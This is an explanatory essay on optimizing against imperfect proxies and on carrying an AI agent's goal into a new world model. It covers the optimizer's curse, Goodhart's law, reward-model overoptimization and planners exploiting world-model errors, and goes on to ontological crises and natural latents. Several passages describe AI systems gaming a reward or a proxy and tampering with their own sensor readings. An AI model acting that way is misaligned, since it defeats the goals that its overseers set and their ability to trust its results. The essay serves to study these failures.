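Suppose every option is worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 1.5 on average among 10 options and 2.5 among 100, but the chosen option is still worth 0. This disappointment, the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value, is smaller if some options are better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures gives an average disappointment with three options of 0.85 if they are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart and 0.21 if they are 2 apart.

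The curse makes the estimate too high, but the choice may still be good. Suppose the true values of 100 options also vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate has an estimate of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, which is much better than the average of 0 for a random pick.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each one toward what was plausible beforehand. In this example, the agent should halve every estimate, which doesn't change the ranking. The adjustment could change the ranking if some estimates were less reliable than others. For example, an estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.6 if its error has a standard deviation of 2, while an estimate of 2 shrinks only to 1 if its error has a standard deviation of 1, so the second option becomes the better choice.

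A bounded agent that switches to a coarser model can make the curse worse because the estimates have larger errors and the agent may use the computing power it saves to compare more options. If the errors double and the agent compares 100 equally good options instead of 10, the average disappointment rises from 1.5 to 5.

### Goodhart effects

Shrinking the estimates would not have helped with the wall, because the error there isn't random. With equal shares, the highest gradient is always 1.8 times the mean, so the mean predicts it exactly. The optimizer changed the shares and raised this ratio to 5. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

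Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms. The *regressional* one is essentially the optimizer's curse, and Bayesian methods can correct it. In the *extremal* one, the search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. In the *causal* one, raising the proxy doesn't affect the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't improve it. In the *adversarial* one, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose.

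A proxy can look reliable in ordinary use and still have its maximum in the worst place. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator has three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and proxy score is 0.88, because C is rare. But an optimizer that maximizes the score always produces C, so average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

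A proxy that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks them correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. If the error varies between options, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law has a very weak effect. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores, so searching harder makes the result worse.

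### Checking the fine model along the way

Engineers can still search with a coarse model if they keep checking it against the fine one. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, describe the following procedure:

1. Calculate the objective and its slope in the fine model at the current design. Correct the coarse model so that it has the same value and slope there.
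2. Find the best design according to the corrected model within a limited distance, called the *trust region*.
3. Evaluate that design in the fine model, and move to it only if it is an improvement.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one. Shrink the region if the ratio is below a threshold, typically 0.10, and widen it if the ratio is above another, typically 0.75. Then repeat.

This version doesn't handle strict limits, so suppose the wall's designer subtracts a penalty for wear instead. The mean gradient is fixed at 1, and the wall's value is its heat flow minus one fifth of the square of its highest local gradient. The coarse model uses the mean gradient in the penalty, so it always subtracts 0.2. Optimizing over it without checks would lead the designer to use 10 percent of the poor conductor, for a predicted value of 4.8. The actual value of that wall is 0, while the wall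 with equal shares is worth 1.15.

Suppose the designer starts at 50 percent with a trust region of 20 percentage points, and cuts the region to a quarter of the last step whenever the ratio is too low.

| Proposed change | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.43 | 0.09 | accept, same region |
| 30% to 10% | 1.03 | −1.25 | reject, shrink to 5 points |
| 30% to 35% | 0.051 | 0.001 | accept, shrink to 1.25 points |
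| 35% to 33.75% | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | accept, same region |

Further steps lead to the true optimum at 32.5 percent, where the wall is worth 1.25. The corrected model had exactly the right value and slope at 30 percent, but it was badly wrong about a wall 20 points away.

Alexandrov and colleagues outline a proof that, from any starting design, the procedure finds designs at which the slope of the fine model's objective is as close to zero as desired. They state it for a quantity to be minimized, and it relies on four assumptions:

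- The objective can't fall without limit.
- Its slope exists everywhere and changes without sudden jumps.
- The curvature of the coarse models stays within a fixed bound.
- Each step achieves, according to the coarse model, at least a fixed fraction of the improvement that a straight-line approximation would predict.

The coarse model doesn't have to be accurate far from the current design, although a poor one may slow progress. A slope of zero shows only that no small change would help, so the result may not be the best design overall. The survey *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Optimization* (2024) notes that such methods may struggle when the objective has several peaks. Related versions can also lack part of the guarantee. For example, the one in *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) may keep rejecting designs forever.

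An agent could also use the ratio of actual to predicted improvement to choose its level of detail. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest that an optimizer may need a finer model when the ratio is low and may be able to use a coarser one when it is high. To compute the ratio, the agent has to evaluate its goal in the fine model at each new point, or try a small step in the world and observe the result. For example, an agent that sorts an inbox could archive ten emails, ask the user whether that was right, and only then continue. This works only if the user can undo a bad step.

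### Learned world models

Some AI agents plan by searching for good actions with a *world model*, a program that has learned to predict the effects of their actions. *Model exploitation* happens when the search finds actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured it by carrying out a standard planner's current plan after every round of search. In each round, the planner used the model to evaluate 300 sequences of actions, then concentrated the next round around the 30 with the best predictions.

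In one task, the agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. Its plans solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds of optimization, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the model predicted that the plans kept getting better. After 10 rounds, an average of 85 percent of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real. After 20 rounds, only 44 percent was, so the planner was choosing between plans mostly based on the model's errors.

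Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. The rates were highest on the door task, where the cause was unusual. The position labels in the training data were wrong, and the model underestimated by half how far each action moved the agent. When the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model, the standard planner's failure rate on previously solved problems fell from 52 to 5 percent. The planner had exploited a fault that the ordinary measure of the model's prediction error had not revealed.

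In practice, planners don't always exploit a model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright. It attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. In the door task, stopping each search after 10 rounds and allowing a second plan raised success to 88 percent.

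*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why optimizing over a model can go wrong even when the model's average error is small. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies where the one with the higher value in the model has the lower value in reality. A model is therefore exploitable if some small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers its real value. The paper proves that a model is exploitable whenever the agent can vary its policy continuously, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a planner will find such a pair of policies, or that the difference in value will be large.

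The paper also bounds the size of these disagreements. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The model and reality can then disagree about two policies by at most 0.09 each way if the discount factor is 0.9, and by at most 9 if it is 0.99. These limits are 0.9 and 9 percent of the highest possible total reward, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate model.

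### Reward models

Developers of language models often use a *reward model* as a stand-in for human judgment. This is a network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that with more optimization for this score, true quality first rises and then levels off or falls.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional comparison data helps. A large model stood in for human judges, so the researchers knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40 percent. The researchers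 compare the task to picking from independent, normally distributed values with noisy information, much as in the optimizer's curse.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. In a larger test after training, 141 of 320 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

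Retraining the reward model on new human feedback is similar to recalibrating a coarse engineering model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining can slow the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Is caution enough?

A planner can try to avoid these errors by penalizing plans with uncertain outcomes, often measuring uncertainty by how much several separately trained models disagree. Such a penalty can rule out good plans along with bad ones. Suppose one plan has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 1, and another has an estimated value of 14 with a standard error of 4. If the planner subtracts two standard errors, it scores them 8 and 6 and chooses the first. If the original estimates already include any Bayesian adjustment and are right on average, this choice loses an average of 4.

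*SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, also objects that methods that keep an agent where its model is reliable give up any improvement available elsewhere. The agent could explore to make its model reliable in more places, but for a car this means driving badly. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often limit how far the language model may move from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues show that too tight a limit gives up possible gains, while too loose a limit risks over-optimization. In their theory, the best limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

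Tian and colleagues tested several precautions on the door task. Restricting actions to the range of the training data raised success from 39 to 52 percent, and penalizing disagreement among five models raised it to 61 percent. Their own method raised it to 76 percent. It uses a small network to infer the action between each predicted state and the next, and penalizes plans whose actions don't match. But the precautions sometimes hurt performance where the planner already worked well. Restricting actions lowered success from 77 to 70 percent in another navigation task, and their own method lowered it from 100 to 92 percent and from 67 to 52 percent in two of the six combinations with little exploitation.

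A penalty for disagreement also can't correct an error that all the models share. If several coarse models of the wall contain only the mean gradient, they all make the same prediction for the design with 10 percent of the poor conductor, so the penalty is zero. Likewise, if a summary omits the user's instruction to wait, five models given that summary may all classify deleting the emails as allowed.

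## How can a goal written for one model be carried into another?

Checking a plan against a better model helps only if the agent can express its goal in that model. If the model lacks the terms the goal uses, the agent has to translate the goal first. De Blanc calls this problem an *ontological crisis* and proposes a way to resolve it.

An agent whose goal concerned only its own sensor readings would never face such a crisis, because a new model of the world leaves the possible readings unchanged. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal, is one example. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfying because designers care about the outside world, and the agent might tamper with the signal instead of changing that world.

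### Letting each model simulate the other

De Blanc's method applies to *finite state models*. Such a model has a fixed number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on x and the previous state. A matrix Tˣ holds these probabilities, with one column for each previous state. The new state then sets the probability of each sensor reading, and a matrix A holds those probabilities. The old model (0) and the new one (1) may have different numbers of states, but they share actions and readings.

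The method is to find a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. The choice of φ may depend only on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart.

De Blanc also needs a map in the opposite direction, written ψ here, and chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other. This is a probabilistic form of bisimulation. To predict an action in the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model, applies the old model's rules and translates the result back. The best pair of maps minimizes

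Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The sums run over the actions. D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns, which measure how far the simulated probabilities are from the model's own.

The paper prints the two sensor terms differently, as D(A₁ ‖ ψA₀φ) and D(A₀ ‖ φA₁ψ), but those matrices can't be multiplied in that order. In the first term, A₀φ gives one probability for each sensor reading, while ψ takes one for each old state. The version above follows the paper's text, which says that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁ψ close to A₀.

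### The corridor that was longer than expected

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score. It reached several different solutions from random starting points. The table shows the best of ten runs. The fourth column shows the result of applying the same map to a second, invented goal, in which each step to the right adds 1.

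| Place in new model | Counterpart in old model | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 | Chance of returning to the same place after translation there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 72% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 100% |

The goal stays at the right end, as intuition suggests. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. (One printed entry, 0.137, is a misprint, since multiplying the matrices gives 0.001.) This holds at the ends of the corridor, but the middle place comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time. The old model also predicts badly from the middle place. For a step to the right, it gives the correct place a probability of 36 percent and the right end 50 percent.

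The goal survives this poor fit because the right end has its own sensor reading, which matches the new right end to the old one. Other goals have no such reading to identify them. Suppose the agent's task had been to stand at the third place from the left because there is a radiator there. The same map would give the fourth place in the new model a utility of 1 and the third only about 0.5, because the fourth place, like the old third, is one step from the right end. The agent would therefore walk past the radiator. Neither model includes the radiator, so we can't tell from their structure whether the goal depends on distance from the left end or from the right.

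### Two perfect maps with opposite goals

Symmetry can make the choice of map completely arbitrary. Suppose an agent wants a valve open. It can press a button, which switches the valve between open and closed, or wait, which changes nothing. Its sensor gives the same reading in both positions. The agent then adopts a new model in which the mechanism is a plunger, either up or down. Pressing the button moves the plunger, and waiting leaves it in place.

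One map pairs "up" with "open", and another pairs "up" with "closed". The two models simulate each other perfectly under either map, so both get the best possible score of zero. But the agent wants the plunger up under the first map and down under the second. A hill-climbing program would end at one or the other depending on its random starting point. A sensor that reacted to the open valve would break the tie. Knowing that the valve is now open and the plunger is now up would also break it, but de Blanc's formula doesn't use the agent's knowledge of its present state.

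A map can pair the right states and still carry a goal over badly. Suppose an old model gives positions in whole meters, from 0 to 9, with one unit of utility per meter, and the new model uses decimeters, from 0 to 99. If the map drops the last digit, every position from 30 to 39 is worth 3, and the agent has no reason to move from 30 to 38. A probabilistic map can make these jumps in value more gradual, as when the middle of the corridor got a value of 1.5.

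Designers could also state in advance what makes a translated utility function good, such as smoothness, symmetry or simplicity. The agent would then choose the function that best meets those criteria while keeping the old average within each group. Here a straight line works, giving position x a utility of (x − 4.5)/10. But the agent's old goal may not supply the criteria. For example, it may make the agent cautious about running out of money without settling whether the agent should be equally cautious about a newly discovered resource.

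An agent may not need to search for a map if the evidence for a new model also provides one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for adding velocities that agrees with the old rule at low speeds. When the agent does need to search, de Blanc acknowledges that the method is not practical for large models. A map between a model with 1,000 states and one with a million has a billion entries.

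### Goals about things that may not exist

De Blanc's agent at least has its old goal in a form it can read, but a machine meant to help a person has to work with a goal that belongs to the person's model of the world. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by John Wentworth, starts from the fact that people mostly value *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone whose friend disappeared years ago may want that friend to be happy. The wish is about the friend, not about what the person sees or believes, and it may come true without the person ever finding out.

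Suppose the person values the happiness of ghosts. An assistant that cared only about the person's beliefs could fake cheerful messages from the ghosts, which isn't what the person wants. An assistant that cared about the ghosts themselves would find nothing in its model to make happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. "Ghost" probably doesn't correspond to anything, but "tree" presumably does, because trees form a pattern that even a very different mind could use to make predictions.

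An assistant that plans with the person's model may make bad predictions. If it plans with a better model, the things the person values may be undefined. Wentworth explains why the usual kinds of feedback don't avoid this choice:

- A person who ranks pictures of possible worlds will miss an atrocity that the pictures don't show. The assistant may learn that people mind mass killings only when they appear in the news.
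- A person who ranks the assistant's possible actions has to predict their effects, and some actions may not fit the person's model at all. Someone living before modern science could not have judged a plan for genetic engineering.
- A person's own behavior reveals nothing about how much they value the happiness of people whom their choices never affect.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates "warrantless goals", such as finding a sister who does not exist, from goals that a change in detail or context has unsettled. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If an agent's model replaces atoms with smaller particles, a good map between the old model and the new one can reconnect a goal about atoms, but mapping cannot fix a goal whose object does not exist.

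### Finding what plays the old role

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y should take over X's role in the utility function. Suppose that people valued warmth in the world for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, they would still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and drop the preference.

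Heat is an easy case, because moving particles do everything that heat was supposed to do. They melt ice, for example, and pass their motion from hot objects to cold ones. The choice is harder when one concept turns out to cover two different things. People might have valued the "heat" of chili peppers along with that of a fireplace. Physics and biology can explain how the two differ, but that explanation doesn't settle whether people should go on valuing both.

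Arbital gives a more serious example. Suppose people have always valued "persons", by which they meant whole human minds. If they now define a person by brain regions and mental abilities, whether chimpanzees count depends on how they word the definition. They could still disagree about this even if they knew every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains.

The recommendation is a value judgment, not a theorem. Arbital concedes that an agent could also resolve its confusion by no longer caring about warmth, and that it would then be just as consistent as an agent that valued moving particles. Its argument is aimed at people who have not yet chosen and would rather not end up valuing nothing.

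A rescue also needs something that plays the old role at least roughly. Someone who tended graves to please their ancestors' ghosts, and no longer believes in ghosts, might stop, carry on for the sake of living relatives, or try to do what the ancestors would have wanted. The last two options each keep a different part of the old practice, and the original goal doesn't rank them.

### Keeping the old model as the standard of value

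An agent could keep its goal unchanged by predicting outcomes with the new model, then describing each one in the old model's terms before giving it a value. People seem to do something like this, since a chemist can know what a meal is made of and still judge it as a meal. This works well as long as the old model remains reliable at its own level of detail.

However, describing an outcome in the old terms requires a map from the new model to the old one, which is what the agent lacked. The agent could instead use the old model to infer the state from the predicted sensor readings, but in de Blanc's corridor this soon fails. Suppose the agent starts at the left end and steps right three times. The four-place model implies that it is now at the right end and will see the end wall. It is actually at the fourth of five places, and the sensor reports neither end. The old model gives that reading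 a probability of zero, so the agent can't use it to infer where it is.

The agent would cope better if its old model allowed for an occasional failed step. It would infer that one step had failed, and another step would bring it to the right-hand end. But an agent with a flexible model may explain a larger surprise in a strange way, as when the diamond maximizer took nuclear physics for a computer simulation. Judging by sensor readings also brings back the risk of tampering. The corridor agent could meet its goal under the old model by holding a picture of the right-hand wall in front of its sensor.

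The engineer's base model is also a fixed standard, but it is the most accurate model available. If a coarse model of a bracket gives different results, the engineer corrects the coarse model. An agent that keeps its old model as the standard of value uses the less accurate model as its reference. When the old and new models conflict, the agent follows the new one on facts but the old one on value.

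This prevents the agent from using the engineer's error formula directly. The formula multiplies residuals by adjoint weights, and both come from the base model, whereas here the goal is written in the old model and the better equations are in the new one. Experiments can't settle a dispute about the standard either. An engineer who doubts the base model can load a real bracket until it breaks, but no measurement will show whether a diamond made of carbon-14 meets the designers' original goal.

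### Staying uncertain, or asking

If several translations seem reasonable, an agent could give each one a probability and maximize the average utility. This works well if the translations mostly agree. For example, an agent unsure whether chili peppers count as warm can still heat a cold house by lighting a fire, because a fire counts as warm under either translation.

The average can mislead an agent that looks for the most efficient way to raise it. Suppose the agent is 80 percent sure that only fires count and 20 percent sure that peppers count too. One dollar buys 1 unit of warmth from a fire or, if peppers count, 10 units from peppers. The expected value of a dollar is then 1 for fires and 2 for peppers, so the agent would spend its whole budget on peppers, even though it thinks they are probably worthless. In the valve example, if both maps are equally likely, each position of the plunger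 is worth 0.5, and the average gives the agent no reason to act. More observations wouldn't help, because both maps predict them equally well.

Arbital therefore recommends asking the programmers about ambiguous cases, especially where different translations would lead to different plans. They could settle, for example, whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. But they can answer only questions they understand, and the agent needs to know who to ask. If its old model defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may no longer be able to find them.

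A commenter on Arbital's entry disputes this last difficulty. If an agent learned from experience what a programmer is, it could use the same procedure to find programmers in its new model. The commenter thinks the whole problem may come from examples like the diamond maximizer, in which designers write the goal into a model by hand. This is a good reply for concepts the agent can relearn from examples. It doesn't settle cases the examples don't cover, such as carbon-14, and it depends on the procedure still picking out the same thing after the rest of the model has changed.

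### Do values persist as a mind revises its concepts?

According to Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. A stronger version adds that pursuing a strange goal need not involve any difficulty beyond that of achieving it. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues against the stronger version. Taylor reasons that intelligence and goals are not independent, because more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and goals are most naturally expressed in terms of an ontology. Taylor finds the existing methods for translating goals between ontologies unsatisfying, including de Blanc's, but would withdraw this argument if someone found a good one.

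*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that an agent that wants only paperclips has to keep spending resources on translating "paperclip" into its latest physics. Agents that value intelligence and new options for their own sake don't have this burden, so the essay predicts that they will win in the long run, though not that they will be kind to people.

A small burden could matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose two agents double their resources in every period, but one then loses 1 percent to translation. After 100 periods, it has 37 percent as much as the other, though both have kept their original goals. The argument is about which agents come to dominate, and it doesn't show that a particular agent could not carry its goal into a new model. The essay's author also concedes that an agent with a narrow goal might gain control early and then suppress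 its competitors. Evidence against the argument, in the author's view, would be increasingly capable models that kept their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.

People's values have survived revolutions in physics, but someone who stops believing in God may change what they live for, because some religious goals refer directly to God. Even then, the person may keep part of the goal for a different reason. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who loses her faith but goes on helping the poor because she now values the common good.

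In *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), Bostock applies the question to language models, which learn to imitate a helpful character from text written by people. A much more intelligent model would need concepts that are missing from that text, and its goals would have to change to fit them. Bostock argues that how a mind's goals change depends on how it learns. People grow up and reflect, while developers train models on large numbers of programming and mathematics problems, so a person and a model could start with similar values and extend them differently.

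One commenter replied that the motivations a developer reinforces throughout training will probably persist. Another pointed out that people who made themselves much more intelligent would have no example to follow either. The second reply weakens the contrast between people and machines, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty for either.

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), the AI researcher Goertzel proposes measuring how well a system's goals persist. A system *stores* a goal if it contains a sentence that states the goal. The goal is *stable* if the system limits its deliberate changes to itself so that the goal doesn't drift. The system *possesses* the goal if, after someone deletes the sentence, it rebuilds the goal from its memories and habits and acts on it again. To test this, a researcher could copy the system, damage the goal in various ways, and record whether and how fast the old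 behavior returns.

Goertzel's analysis also covers a series of small changes. Suppose each change moves the system 1 unit further from its goal, and repair then halves the total distance. The distance never exceeds 2 units, however many changes follow. If repair removed only half a unit each time, the distance would grow without limit, although no single change would look alarming. Goertzel has worked out the theory but has not yet run the experiments.

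When a change affects the parts of a system that support a goal, Goertzel's design still requires a map for translating the old structure into the new one, just as reorganizing a database does. Without the map, the repair process can't find where to reattach the goal.

The valve agent's goal was definite in the old model and became ambiguous only when the agent had to express it in terms of the plunger. This casts doubt on another of Goertzel's conclusions, that a system never had one definite value if two repair routes rebuild different goals from the same damage. Either way, designers could look for such ambiguities before an update by having several copies of an agent rebuild the goal from different memories, then asking the user about any choice on which the copies disagree.

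## Which concepts are guaranteed to survive a change of model?

The agent that wanted a valve open had two equally good ways to carry its goal into the plunger model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that rule out this kind of ambiguity. It starts from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal parts. Matching predictions therefore don't show that a concept in one model has a counterpart in the other, but the paper's theorem identifies the concepts that always have one.

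### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem divides what an agent can observe into parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a photograph of a bicycle. A model uses latent variables to explain how the parts are related.

A latent variable *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once its value is known. The two halves of the photograph resemble each other because they show the same frame in the same light. If someone already knows everything about the frame and the light that affects both halves, looking at the left half won't help them predict the right.

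A variable is *redundant* if either part alone determines it. For example, the color of the frame is redundant if a person can tell it from either half. A redundant variable R satisfies R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the parts and f₁ and f₂ are the rules for determining R from each.

A *natural latent* is a mediator that is also redundant. The frame's color doesn't qualify, because the halves also share the lighting. Color and lighting together would qualify if each half revealed both and the halves had nothing else in common. Exact natural latents are unusual, and the interesting cases are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some fact is always the same in both parts and the parts are independent once that fact is known.

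### Why the translation works

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, perhaps from a different model. In the exact case, the argument takes four steps:

1. Fix a value of M. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. The two readings f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are then independent as well, since each uses only one part.
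3. The two readings are also always equal, because R is redundant.
4. Independent quantities can't always be equal unless they are constant. If R could still be red or blue with equal probability, the two readings would disagree half the time. So R has only one possible value for each value of M.

Suppose an agent switches from describing bicycles by their color to describing them by the chemistry of their paint. If the new model explains everything that the two halves of the photograph share, then its state determines the color. The agent can also find the translation by using the new model to predict the left half, then applying the old rule f₁ to get the color.

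If both models use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they carry the same information under different names.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that a concept must be redundant if designers can recover it from every model that explains the dependence between the parts. One such model uses the left half of the photograph as its latent variable. This is an odd choice, but the left half does mediate, since anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the right half by seeing it again. Another model could use the right half. The concept must be recoverable from both models, so each half must determine it, which is what redundancy means.

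Redundancy alone would be enough for translation, but a useless concept that applies to everything would also translate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that the original concept also mediates, so that it includes everything the parts have in common. This second condition matters less for a goal. An agent that cares only about the color of bicycles needs its concept of color to survive, whether or not that concept also covers the light.

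### The temperature of a gas

The standard physical example is a gas that has settled down in a closed container. The parts are separate chunks of the gas, each described molecule by molecule. All the chunks have the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about those of a distant one, so temperature also mediates.

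Wentworth's yearly research plan, *The Plan* (2025), explains why this doesn't depend on who is observing the gas. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion. Soon, the only information still useful for prediction is in quantities that collisions can't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A far more intelligent observer would face the same limit, because its first measurements would also contain some error.

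Temperature is very nearly redundant over chunks of a gas only when the chunks are large. In a simple gas such as argon, the average energy of a million atoms gives the temperature to within about 0.08 percent, while the energy of a single atom gives it only to within about 82 percent.

### Two batches of coin flips

In the approximate case, the theorem limits how uncertain R can be once M is known. It measures this by entropy, the average number of bits needed to settle the remaining uncertainty:

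H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_med is the mutual information between the two parts when M is known, and ε_red is the largest uncertainty about R that remains after seeing just one part.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which is whichever side came up more often. The coin's bias is its probability of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0.

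The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. Anyone can calculate it from the first batch and nearly always guess it from the second. A thousand flips reveal a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves the median in real doubt only for coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half. These make up about 6 percent of all coins, and each contributes up to 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact calculation gives an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits.

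By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median, making one of the errors zero. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The translation works in only one direction. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips were heads, the second batch will probably have about 900 heads too. The median is just "heads", which doesn't account for this similarity, and an agent that kept only the median could not recover the bias.

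### Which assumptions hold for a better model?

The guarantee depends on three assumptions about the old model and the new one:

- They make the same predictions about the chosen parts.
- They divide the world into the same parts.
- The new model's latent variables explain all the dependence between those parts.

The first assumption requires the two models to agree only about the chosen parts, so a more accurate model can still differ in its other predictions. Suppose a stone is either diamond or glass, and the parts are the hardness and sparkle of its left and right halves. A model with atoms and a model with nuclei can agree about these measurements while disagreeing about what happens in a reactor. Either half is enough to show whether the stone is diamond, so if the nuclear model explains why the halves match, it must also determine whether the stone is diamond.

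This would help the diamond maximizer a lot. The agent can't learn the total amount of diamond in the world from any single stone, so the total isn't redundant, but it could translate "diamond" for each stone and add up the results. This still wouldn't settle whether a stone made of carbon-14 should count as diamond. If the measurements include radioactivity, the old model is wrong about such a stone and the first assumption fails. If they don't, the translation counts the stone as diamond even though nobody decided that it should.

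The second assumption holds if the parts are regions of space or readings from a sensor. It fails if the old model defines the parts in its own terms, for example as two groups of type-6 atoms, because the nuclear model has no such groups. The valve goal fails instead because the agent's sensor can't detect the valve's position, so "open" is not redundant.

A more detailed model will often satisfy the third assumption, but a coarser one often won't. For example, a user's instruction to wait, given at the start of a session, affects how the user reacts at the end. If a summary omits the instruction, the agent's model no longer explains why those two parts of the session are related. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the agent can recover the instruction, and the agent can't.

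The agent's own actions can also undo redundancy. Every chunk of air in a room normally has about the same temperature, so an agent told to warm the room could check any of them. If it heats only the air around the thermometer, the temperatures will differ. The theorem applies to one fixed set of probabilities, and an agent that searches for unusual actions may change them. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to this research, makes the general point that latent variables are specific to an environment, so an agent needs new ones when the environment changes.

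### When predictions are only nearly the same

Two real models rarely make identical predictions, even about a few chosen parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by the theory's developers, shows that models with similar predictions don't always have similar natural latents.

In the counterexample, someone sends a million random bits down a line. X₁ is the message sent, and X₂ is the message received. One agent is almost certain that the line works and the two messages are identical. Another is almost certain that the line is broken and the received bits are random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly one in a million billion.

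For the first agent, the natural latent is the whole message. For the second, the two ends of the line have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The agents' predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used for errors throughout the theory, but their latents differ by a million bits.

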